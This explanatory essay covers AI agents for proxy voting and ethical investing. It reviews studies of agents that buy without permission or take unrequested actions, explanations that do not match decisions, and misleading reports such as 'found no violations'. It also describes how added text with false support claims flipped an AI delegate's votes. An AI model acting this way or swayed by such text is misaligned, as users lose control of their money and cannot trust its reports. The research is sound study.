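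Most index funds, which hold every company in a stock market index, rely on proxy advisers for guidance on these votes. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate this business. In the last few years the three largest American index fund managers, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, have begun to offer some investors a menu of voting policies, most of them written by the two advisers. A policy sets out how to vote on each kind of question. Investors can choose a policy but not individual votes, and the manager applies the chosen policy to their portion of the fund's shares.

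### Who picks the ESG policy

Vanguard (2026) reported that 507,000 investors with $151 billion in assets took part in its programme, up from 82,000 investors a year earlier. The programme covers funds worth about $4 trillion, so investors have chosen a policy for a little under 4% of the money. The table shows their choices, weighted by assets.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
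| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Copy other shareholders' votes | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Do not vote | 2% | 2% | not offered | not offered |

The Egan-Jones policy opposes ESG proposals unless they directly contribute to a company's revenue, as Segal (2026) explains in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*. The Glass Lewis ESG policy is based on the view that disclosing and reducing ESG risks can improve investment returns. An investor who chooses it to help workers therefore gets a policy with a financial rationale, much as someone who relies on an MSCI rating gets a rating with one.

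The ESG policy is more popular among younger investors and women. Segal reports that 38.8% of investors under 30 chose it, compared with 16.2% of those aged 62 to 80. Among women the share was 25%, and among men 15%. Vanguard attributes the latest fall in the policy's overall share to adding new funds, which changed the mix of investors. In its ESG U.S. Stock ETF, which has been in the programme since 2023, the share choosing the ESG policy rose from 73% to 78%. This is consistent with Vanguard's explanation, although people who bought an ESG fund are not representative of other investors. Even in that fund, 22% chose something else, so an agent should not assume that a user who owns an ESG fund wants ESG votes.

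The choice also affects fewer votes now. Morningstar counted 331 votes on governance and sustainability resolutions in the year to June 2026, about half the number in 2024, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*.

### How well fourteen policies fit

Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan (2024) tested how closely such menus match people's views in *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Public and Investor Preferences?* In December 2023 they surveyed 3,485 American adults, each of whom answered 37 of 46 questions that come up in company votes, such as whether a company should aim for net zero emissions by 2050 or stop lobbying the government. They then read the 14 policies, averaging 57 pages each, that ISS and Glass Lewis offered to some of BlackRock's institutional clients, and worked out how each one would direct votes on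 the same questions.

A policy's agreement with a person is the share of questions on which the policy voted as that person wished, leaving out questions where the person was unsure. The best-fitting policy agreed with the average person 76.7% of the time, so it would vote against their wishes on nearly one question in four. The best of 14 random policies would agree about 64% of the time over 37 questions, so the menu's advantage over chance is about 13 percentage points. Comparing it with a single random policy, which would agree half the time, would overstate that advantage at about 27 points.

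The figure also assumes that all investors find their best match, but the policies' names are little help in finding it. The Glass Lewis climate policy supports disclosing the pay gap between women and men, while the ISS climate policy supports neither that nor paid sick leave. The ISS Catholic policy supports lobbying disclosure, while the Glass Lewis Catholic policy takes no position on it. As with ESG raters, two policies with the same label differ in what they cover and how they treat it.

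Most investors also have a shorter menu. Vanguard's has only five options, and a shorter list can never fit better than a longer one that includes it. Among the 14, Glass Lewis's Taft-Hartley policy would be an obvious choice for someone concerned about workers, since it follows the guidelines of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. It was one of the five policies that were most often a person's best match, but Vanguard does not offer it.

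The average best fit was 77.5% for Democrats and 74.3% for Republicans, and many more Republicans than Democrats had a best fit below 70%. Montagnes and colleagues also estimated the positions of people and policies on a common scale, much as political scientists use votes to place legislators from left to right. The policies covered only a small part of the range of opinion. Many people, often Democrats, were well to the left of every policy, and Republicans were far from the policies on a second dimension, which covers lobbying, campaign finance and board diversity. Democrats on the far left could still have high agreement scores because a moderately left-leaning policy matches their votes on most yes-or-no questions.

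The menu fit people considerably better when the researchers added a policy that takes the majority's side on each question. By itself, this policy agreed with the average person 78.1% of the time, more than the best of the 14 on the menu, and adding it raised the average best fit to 83.7%. When the researchers gave more weight to people with more shares, the majority policy alone reached only 74.3%, below the menu's 77%, but adding it still raised the best fit to 82.7%. A real version would need rules for questions that were not in the survey.

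Some of the measured misfit may come from the method. The researchers assumed that a policy would oppose proposals on any issue it did not mention. They also counted all questions equally, so an investor who cares only about labour could be represented much better or worse than average. Respondents also answered without considering costs. In a talk summarised in the Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences?*, Montagnes said the survey was meant to capture what people ideally want companies to do. Some might change their minds if they knew the effect on profits.

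### JPMorgan's tool and the American rules

In January 2026 it emerged that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes and rely on an AI system called Proxy IQ. The system takes over the advisers' data collection, research and recommendations, according to IPE. JPMorgan said little about how it would work. It presented the tool as an extension of its own analysts' work, so Proxy IQ seems designed to apply the manager's view of a good vote to all its clients' shares rather than give each client a say. Rob Hardy, who used to run this work at JPMorgan, suggested that clients ask which votes are automatic, which a person always reviews, and who is responsible for mistakes.

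Proxy advisers have kept their influence so far. *ISS Maintains Influence on 2026 Voting Outcomes* (Morrison, 2026) describes the consultancy Teneo's analysis of votes at large American companies in the first half of 2026. When ISS recommended voting against management, opposition often matched or exceeded the 2025 level.

American regulators want fund managers to rely less on proxy advisers. Brian Daly, who heads the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recommended AI as one alternative in his January 2026 speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. He was speaking for himself, not the Commission. He described an agent that could read hundreds of company documents, compare them with "your expressed values" and recommend votes almost for free. Daly was addressing professional advisers, so "your" referred first to their values. He added that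 people must review the agent's output and that its use should be transparent and auditable. He also praised voting menus, provided they offer enough options and explain clearly how each would vote.

The SEC's own guidance, *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, followed in December 2026. Under it, an adviser and an index fund or similar client can agree that the adviser will never vote, will only abstain or will vote only on certain matters, as long as the adviser discloses this fully and the client gives informed consent. Almazora reports that the guidance also permits copying other shareholders' votes and letting a fund's investors state their preferences or pick from a menu. Letting investors state their preferences could leave room for personal agents, though this is an inference.

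An adviser who does vote must understand the client's objectives and take reasonable care not to act on materially wrong or incomplete information. SEC chair Paul Atkins said on 3 December that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Presumably they would also remain responsible when they use advice from a language model.

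### Asking a model how to vote

The communications consultancy Kekst CNC asked four AI services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, how to vote in nearly 50 contests from 2023 to 2025 in which an activist investor tried to replace some of a company's directors. Estin, Capuano and Fallati describe the results in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*. Ervine (2026) points out in *Proxy Voting* that the services received no voting policy. The results therefore probably resemble what a private shareholder would get by asking a chatbot.

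| | Sided with the company | Sided with the activist |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI services, average | 37% | 45% |
| ISS | 56% | 36% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% | 42% |
| Actual results | 59% | 14% |

Most of the remaining cases were compromises that gave the activist some of the seats. Gemini supported the company least often, in 23% of contests, and Perplexity most often, in 41%. The lean towards activists is not necessarily a mistake, since nobody had said what the votes should achieve. Ervine quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who objected that the real test is whether an agent can follow an investor's own policy.

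When Kekst CNC repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, votes within a single service changed at least once in 38% of the contests. The services search the web, so they may have found different articles each time. Whatever the cause, a shareholder's vote would have depended on when or where they asked.

The AI services also relied on the proxy advisers, citing an ISS or Glass Lewis recommendation as a deciding factor in more than half of their answers. Press releases, which the two sides write themselves, made up almost a third of the cited sources, while leading news media made up 6%.

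Giving a model a written policy makes its task clearer. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave a model ISS's published guidelines, the text of shareholder proposals and the arguments from both sides. The model's votes matched ISS's recommendations 75% of the time. The other 25% could be the model's errors or cases where ISS departed from its own rules. Disagreement was more likely when a company had disclosed employing a governance consultant, which Lee and Souther consider consistent with companies influencing ISS. But companies may also hire consultants for difficult proposals, on which a model and ISS would be most likely to differ anyway.

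The political scientist Andrew Hall got a closer match in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, and a model following them agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. The agreement rate shifted noticeably when the instructions emphasised "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". Hall appears to have adjusted the instructions using the same 35 proposals, so the rate could be lower on new ones.

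In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) built an AI adviser to find the votes that raise a company's value, rather than to follow anyone's personal values. They report that votes in line with its advice led to higher share returns. Returns are an outside standard for judging that system, and an agent voting on a user's ethical views has no such standard.

### A personal AI voter

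Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving every fund investor an AI representative in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. Their example is an investor who supports most climate proposals but makes exceptions for their own industry. No menu is likely to offer that combination, and few people have time to vote on hundreds of proposals themselves.

The representative would learn from a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, at the start and then from time to time. For each proposal $p$, a language model would use what it knows about investor $i$, written $x_i$, to estimate the probability $\pi_i(x_i, p)$ that the investor would support it. The fund would then weight each estimate by the amount invested, $s_i$:

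$$\text{support for } p = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\,\pi_i(x_i, p)$$

Suppose a fund has three investors, who hold $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000, and the model estimates a 60%, 20% and 90% chance that they would support a proposal on factory safety. Weighted by investment, support is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 54%. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or no, support is 70%. If it casts all its shares with the majority, the proposal gets 100% of them. These choices could decide a close vote, but Fulay, Demir and colleagues leave them open.

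After each vote, the representative would tell the investor what it did and why, and the investor could correct it. This could draw people into company votes they now ignore, or encourage them to stop paying attention altogether.

The paper does not test accuracy itself. It cites studies in which models predicted people's answers to surveys and policy questions, and calls for a test against real investors' votes. The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), in which models predicted which proposals from two Brazilian presidential candidates' programmes people would prefer. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a rule that assumed people wanted whatever their side's candidate proposed. That rule treats a programme as a bundle, as a voting menu does, so the result suggests that personal predictions could improve on menus.

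The comparison is less favorable for election advice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports that a language model recommended the same party as a conventional method for just under 70% of respondents. That method compared people's views with experts' assessments of the parties, giving more weight to the issues each person cared about. The model's choice risked a poor match between voter and party in only slightly more than 10% of cases, so a different recommendation was not always a bad one.

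Hall's delegate is the most concrete example of a personal AI shareholder. He worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. He chose this proposal because reasonable people disagree about it. The delegate recommended voting no, for the same reasons he would have given.

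But Hall found that he could reverse the recommendation without changing his values or the substance of the proposal. He did this by adding text to the proposal, including false claims about which investors and advisers supported it. The version based on ISS's principles was harder to sway, though he reversed one of its votes too. Anyone who submits a shareholder proposal has a reason to word it for the agents that will read it. Hall no longer lets his delegate vote unsupervised, and he recommends instructing agents to consider what a proposal would require the company to do and to give little weight to claims about who supports it.

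### Following stated views or judging interests

Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest that an AI representative could eventually vote as the investor would with more time and knowledge. Political theorists have long debated the similar question of whether elected representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents wish, or trustees, who vote for what they believe is best for their constituents.

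Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on public policies such as immigration or the minimum wage. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no vote would be for that person in the short and long term. One version combined the two estimates as

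$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term. Suppose the model gives a yes vote 40 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 60 and 50. With $\alpha = 0.8$, no wins by 58 to 46. With $\alpha = 0.2$, yes wins by 64 to 52. Whoever sets $\alpha$ can therefore decide the vote without changing any of the estimates.

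On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the position the model took when it had no person in mind. The match with that default position rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. The shift was very uneven across groups:

| Invented voters | Match with the model's default as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
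| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income below $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income above $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees generally voted more in line with the experts. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of the trustee role. However, every model's default position on these subjects already matched the experts' view, so the same drift towards the default could explain the improvement.

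A language model generated the voters and their biographies, so the study cannot show how real people would have voted or what would have been good for them. The models are also old, but the larger ones drifted more than the smaller ones, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with scale.

A model's default position can depend on how someone asks. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had nine models vote on 48 Swiss referendums using the official booklets, which give arguments from both sides. The models leaned left on abstract statements but did not do so consistently in these concrete votes. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, regardless of the proposals' political direction. Some models also answered differently in different languages, with consistency ranging from 50% to 98%.

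Most shareholder proposals on social issues are more like the contested policies than like vaccination. A trustee might decide that an investor close to retirement would be better off if companies spent less on wages, and vote against a pay proposal the investor supports. Li and Yu found that many models lean towards ESG, so a trustee might also vote for climate proposals the investor dislikes. A delegate seems the safer default for investors who want their values to count. It could still point out long-term consequences and leave the decision to the investor.

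### A menu or a personal agent

Nobody seems to have compared a menu and a personal agent on the same investors' votes, so it is unclear whether agents would fit people better. An agent would have to agree with its user more than about 77% of the time to beat the 14 policies, and more than about 84% to beat a menu that included the majority policy. An agent can follow the user's views on climate and labour separately, while a user who picks a policy from a menu must accept its positions on both.

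A menu of policies is easier to inspect than a set of personal AI agents. Montagnes and colleagues could measure the fit of the 14 policies because anyone can read them, and their findings are useful to everyone who picks one. If half a million investors each had a personal agent, there would be half a million sets of criteria, and mostly only the owners could notice problems. A policy's errors are also easier to predict. If a policy agrees with an investor on 77 of 100 votes and an agent agrees on 85, the investor can find most of the policy's 23 unwelcome votes in advance by reading it, but will not know which 15 votes the agent will get wrong.

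Publishing an agent's instructions would help. The *Pilot Service*, from one of the *Beyond Bias* researchers, discloses the standard instructions and model version behind its recommendations. But when small changes in wording can reverse a vote, as in Hall's tests, reading the instructions is not enough to predict how the model will vote.

People may also misjudge how well an AI agent represents them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could leave decisions to an agent that followed their written instructions or to one that learned from their past choices. Those who picked the agent that followed instructions believed on average that it matched them better, but the one that learned from their choices did. An investor could make the same mistake when choosing between an agent and a policy menu.

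Investors can also combine a policy menu with an AI agent. An agent could ask a user the questions from the survey, find the closest policy on the menu, and list the issues on which that policy would vote against the user's wishes. An agent can do little more for people who invest through Vanguard's funds, because the programme lets them choose a policy but not cast individual votes. People who own shares directly could have an agent follow a published policy with a few written exceptions, such as always supporting proposals for independent safety audits of factories. They would then need to write and check only the exceptions, and changes to a proposal's wording would be less likely to sway the agent.

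## How users can check the criteria an agent uses

Suppose an agent sells its user's shares in a hotel chain because the user told it to avoid companies that treat their workers badly. The sale doesn't show whether the agent took "badly" to mean low pay, dangerous work or something else. Users can look for such misunderstandings before, during and after the agent's work.

### Getting the criteria in writing

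The simplest check is to have the agent write down its criteria before it trades. For the hotel chain, they might be:

- attributes: the pay and safety of the company's own employees, but not of suppliers' workers
- indicators: court rulings on unpaid wages in the last three years, and serious injuries per 1,000 employees
- weights: none, because a bad result on either indicator is enough to exclude a company
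- threshold: two rulings, or an injury rate twice the national average
- not found: injury figures for agency cleaners

The last line may be the most important, because if agency cleaners do much of the dangerous work and the agent treats the missing figure as zero, the hotel chain will look safer than it is.

Users don't need to check every line. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives the example of a request that mentions performance and seniority. A language model has to decide how to evaluate performance, what seniority means, and where it begins (at a certain age or rank, for example). The paper assumes that each user cares about only some of these choices and would accept any reasonable assumption about the rest. An investor could mark the lines they care about and leave the others to the agent.

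Users should ask for the list of criteria, because agents may not offer it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered directly when asked the question itself. They asked for clarification even less often when given background documents. An agent that has just read a company's annual report may therefore be less likely to ask what "badly" means.

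A user can also approve a description that fits them poorly. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 449 people choose between pairs of films. After each choice, some participants saw what a preference model had inferred about their tastes, such as how much they liked action, and could confirm or remove each inference. They clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used this feedback to one that didn't, although it was no better at predicting their other choices. A user who agrees with every line of an agent's criteria therefore still doesn't know whether those criteria would lead to the decisions they want.

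### Testing two readings on real companies

Applying the criteria to real companies is a better test, and a second interpretation of the instruction shows which companies to look at. Suppose the agent has a list of ten companies and interprets "treats workers badly" first as "exposes workers to serious danger" and then as "pays workers too little to live on".

| Company | Excluded for dangerous work | Excluded for low pay |
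|---|---|---|
| Parcel company | Yes | Yes |
| Mining company | Yes | No |
| Meat packer | Yes | No |
| Hotel chain | No | Yes |
| Clothing retailer | No | Yes |
| Five other companies | No | No |

Each reading excludes three of the ten companies. Both exclude the parcel company and keep the same five, so the user has to review only the four companies on which the readings differ. If both readings had excluded the same three companies, the user would have nothing to review and could leave the wording unsettled until the readings disagreed about a new company.

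This extends Wang's proposal, described earlier, in which the agent tries several sets of weights and asks the user when they lead to different choices. Here, the agent varies the definition instead.

A model also seems to ask better clarifying questions when it first lists the possible interpretations of what it was asked. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared models that did this with models that asked for clarification straight away. Asking straight away worked poorly, and good lists of interpretations consistently improved the results. The test questions came from standard collections of ambiguous questions, and none concerned ethical investing.

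The main weakness is that both readings can be wrong in the same way. For example, both might count only direct employees and so keep a construction company that leaves its dangerous work to subcontractors. Reviewing a few undisputed companies offers a little protection. If the user would object to the decision on one of the six, checking two at random would find it only a third of the time.

The agent should also present the disputed companies in the same format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that small edits to a moral dilemma did little to change whom models blamed, but telling it from another person's point of view or changing how the prompt asked for a judgement shifted the results systematically. Judgements were least stable in borderline cases, and disputed companies are likely to be borderline. A user who sees the injury figures and court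 rulings can judge them without relying on the agent's summary.

### Questions that separate the readings

The agent can often learn what it needs by asking about fewer than four companies. The user might mean one of the two original readings, or might want to exclude companies with either problem, or only those with both. The user's answers about the mining company and the hotel chain are enough to tell these four readings apart.

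| What the user objects to | Mining company | Hotel chain |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work only | Exclude | Keep |
| Low pay only | Keep | Exclude |
| Either problem | Exclude | Exclude |
| Only both together | Keep | Keep |

Asking about the parcel company would not help the agent choose between the four readings, because all four exclude it. The agent can ask about the meat packer and the clothing retailer to check whether any of the four is right. If the user excludes the mining company but keeps the meat packer, none of them is, and the agent should ask why the user treats the two companies differently. The reason may be that the mining company had deaths and the meat packer had only injuries.

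Computer scientists have long used a similar method, called active learning, in which a program chooses the examples a person should label. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) extended it to conversation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, and called their method generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 spent five minutes questioning a person in one of three ways, by inventing cases to judge, asking yes-or-no questions or asking open questions. It then predicted the person's judgements of new cases. One of the three tasks concerned when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The others concerned article recommendations and valid email addresses.

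In six of ten comparisons, the questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user. People found answering them no more demanding than writing. On the bread task, yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs, but the difference could be due to chance. The study had 388 participants, but only 20 to 30 for each method and task.

Some participants also contradicted their own rules. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but accepted an address ending in ".edu". If people do this with email addresses, an investor's written rule about workers probably needs testing on specific cases too.

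Wojtowicz and colleagues found clearer evidence in a second experiment, which tested moral questions. In it, 450 people each judged 20 pairs of actions from everyday dilemmas, and some could confirm or remove inferences about their values. This feedback made predictions of their other judgements 4.5 percentage points more accurate. It helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, as an agent does with a new user.

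A good question is one whose answer could change a decision. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, used this standard to choose among three candidates that GPT-5 wrote for each part of a decision. Two researchers rated whether the answers would reveal preferences that could affect the decision. The best question also depends on the user. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a term one person finds ambiguous may be clear to another, so a fixed questionnaire would ask some users too much and others too little.

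An agent's questions could also influence a user's answers. Li and colleagues compared people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift in their judgements, but GPT-4 only asked for their views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that people's moral inclinations did change after they discussed dilemmas with models that researchers had given a moral outlook. To learn a user's view, an agent should describe the company and ask for a decision, without arguing for one.

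### Criteria that change as people grade

People sometimes discover their criteria only while applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants used a tool called EvalGen to check whether a model had correctly extracted names from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants edited. They also marked some results as good or bad, and EvalGen used these grades to choose automatic tests for the rest.

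Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad results, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more results, they wanted to require this of only most items. One participant didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name extracted without the hashtag symbol. The tool gave both the same test, which looked only for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

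Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade results, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The study was small and its task was technical, so it can't show how often ethical criteria drift in the same way. There is reason to expect that they do, though, since shoppers may not think about who harvests cocoa until an agent mentions child labour.

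If criteria change in this way, a user's approval is provisional until they have seen some decisions. It would be better for the user to approve a draft, grade some companies, revise the draft and approve it again. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. After each revision, the agent should apply the new criteria to its earlier decisions and list the ones that would change. Otherwise the portfolio will mix companies chosen under different criteria.

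Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. A user who starts with "no child labour in the supply chain" may find that this rules out every chocolate maker on the list, and relax it to "has a programme to reduce child labour". That could be a sensible response to the facts, or the user may have lowered the standard to fit what was available. The agent can help by keeping the old version and showing which companies pass only under the new one.

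People can also keep using a criterion they no longer believe in. One of the nine participants twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Users should therefore be able to change old grades, as several participants did.

### Disagreement between models as a warning

A user can also give several language models the same instruction and the same evidence about a company. If the models reach different decisions, the instruction may be unclear.

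In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues applied this idea to the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The main analysis covers more than 300,000 such scenarios.

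Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of two values. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. If six models score 6 and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is about 2, above the researchers' cut-off of 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

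The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three models as judges. One judge, o3, was also one of the five models being checked. All five models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they had disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they had disagreed least. When five different answers all violate the specification, the specification itself may be flawed. Among these cases, the researchers found some where OpenAI's principles contradicted each other or could be read in several ways.

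Disagreement is still a weak sign of a broken rule, since at least one model passed in about nine out of ten high-disagreement scenarios. The three judges also agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), with each pair reaching the same verdict about 70% of the time. Many of their disagreements arose because they interpreted the specification's wording differently.

Disagreement between models matters to investors even if no rule is broken, because the choice of model determines what they own. Suppose three models disagree about the hotel chain. The investor could add "count agency cleaners as employees" to the instruction and run the models again. If they now agree, the instruction was probably unclear. If they still differ, the evidence may be mixed or one model may be making a mistake. Seven models given identical written definitions, for example, still scored the same calls very differently.

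Users can't easily guess which companies the models will disagree about. Boustanifar and Mansouri found more disagreement about larger and faster-growing companies, but together, all the characteristics they examined explained only 20% of the variation in disagreement. Reading the models' justifications may help users find what a disagreement is about. In some cases, two models cited the same feature of a text to support opposite assessments. The user could then look at that feature and decide what it means.

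As in the scoring tests, models that share a bias will agree, so a unanimous answer doesn't prove that the instruction is clear. Choosing models from different developers should help a little, because Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same developer tended to prioritise the same values. It won't remove biases shared by all developers' models.

### When the agent should ask first

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work, but one that never asks may spend money in ways the user would not have allowed. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied when people think an agent should refuse to buy, ask for confirmation or buy automatically. Fifteen people played shoppers with given profiles and chose among these options for 270 possible purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. The study also tested sixteen language models on the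 same cases.

People were more cautious than most of the models. Even when the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible, people withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements. With no personal rules to follow, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had not allowed it.

The models obeyed some limits much better than others. They went ahead in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above the shopper's stated maximum, but in 89% when the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. This suggests that it is better to give an agent limits it can check, such as "never buy from a company on this list", than a general wish to avoid bad employers. But the experiment tested such a limit only for prices.

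The fifteen people also disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.25. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. But for the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothes did no better than guessing on hotels, and vice versa. A user who has taught an agent when to buy groceries without asking may therefore have to teach it again for shares.

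Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's judgements into a short list of rules, such as "confirm first when non-returnable". With these rules, the share of unauthorised purchases fell to between 11% and 48%, depending on the model. The models also held back more often when the person would have let them buy, in 36% of such cases, up from 15%.

Each question has a cost for the user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure it as

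$$\text{cost of a question} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right)$$

where $r$ is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and $v$ is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. Suppose an agent asks whether helping on a family farm counts as child labour, and the question scores 16 and 9. It costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. If the agent asks which country a company is based in, which it could look up, the scores might be 18 and 1, and the cost 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. When two people compared conversations with the same number of questions, they usually found the one with the higher cost more tiring.

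The researchers tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked.

| Maximum number of questions | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score under these limits, but they would have earned much of that score without asking anything. Asking more questions did not guarantee better results. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit learned only 31% of what the simulated shoppers wanted, so the larger problem there was that they failed to ask about things that mattered.

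Users could instead write rules about when the agent must ask for permission. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance.

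| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| A model for safe-looking actions, the user for the rest | 54% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. They sometimes approved an action they had earlier said the agent should never take. They still felt as much in control as the other participants. Yan's study doesn't show why they approved so much, and the difference from the second group could be due to chance. But it suggests that a user with a firm ethical objection should choose "never", because with "ask" they would decide later, when the purchase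 may look harmless.

These studies support having the agent ask the user when two reasonable readings lead to different decisions, when evidence on a deciding indicator is missing, or when an action is expensive or hard to undo. The tests of language models as scorers showed that the agent's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. A separate model may be a better guide. Shimizu and colleagues had a second model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. This check stopped every purchase made on weak evidence and needed about a quarter as many confirmations as asking every time. However, the researchers had built the gaps in evidence into the cases, and real gaps may be harder to spot.

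### Auditing past decisions

Some mistakes will get through, so users also need to review what the agent has done. A useful record would include the version of the criteria the agent used, the companies it considered, the pages it opened, the information it could not find and the action it took. The record should cover rejected companies as well as purchases, because the portfolio alone won't show that the agent wrongly ruled out a good employer.

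A sample will catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If a share $p$ of the decisions is wrong, a random sample of $n$ decisions will include at least one mistake with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 59. An investor with little time might do better to review the largest trades and the companies closest to the threshold.

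An agent's explanation is weak evidence of the criteria it used. A language model writes explanations the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives produced the decision. If it explains a sale afterwards, it may write a plausible justification for a sale it made on other grounds. Asking for reasons first doesn't fully solve this, because it can change the decision. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, switching the order of verdict and explanation was one of the changes that affected whom the models blamed.

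A model's written assessment of the evidence may also have little influence on what it does. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, 60% of the purchases on weak evidence came from models that had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. The shopping agents that said they were looking for a traditional café showed a similar mismatch between what they wrote and what they did.

Reports can leave things out too. An investment agent that couldn't open a supplier's safety audit might report that it "found no violations", which would be true but misleading. Ordinary software can keep a log of every page the agent opened and every search that failed, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

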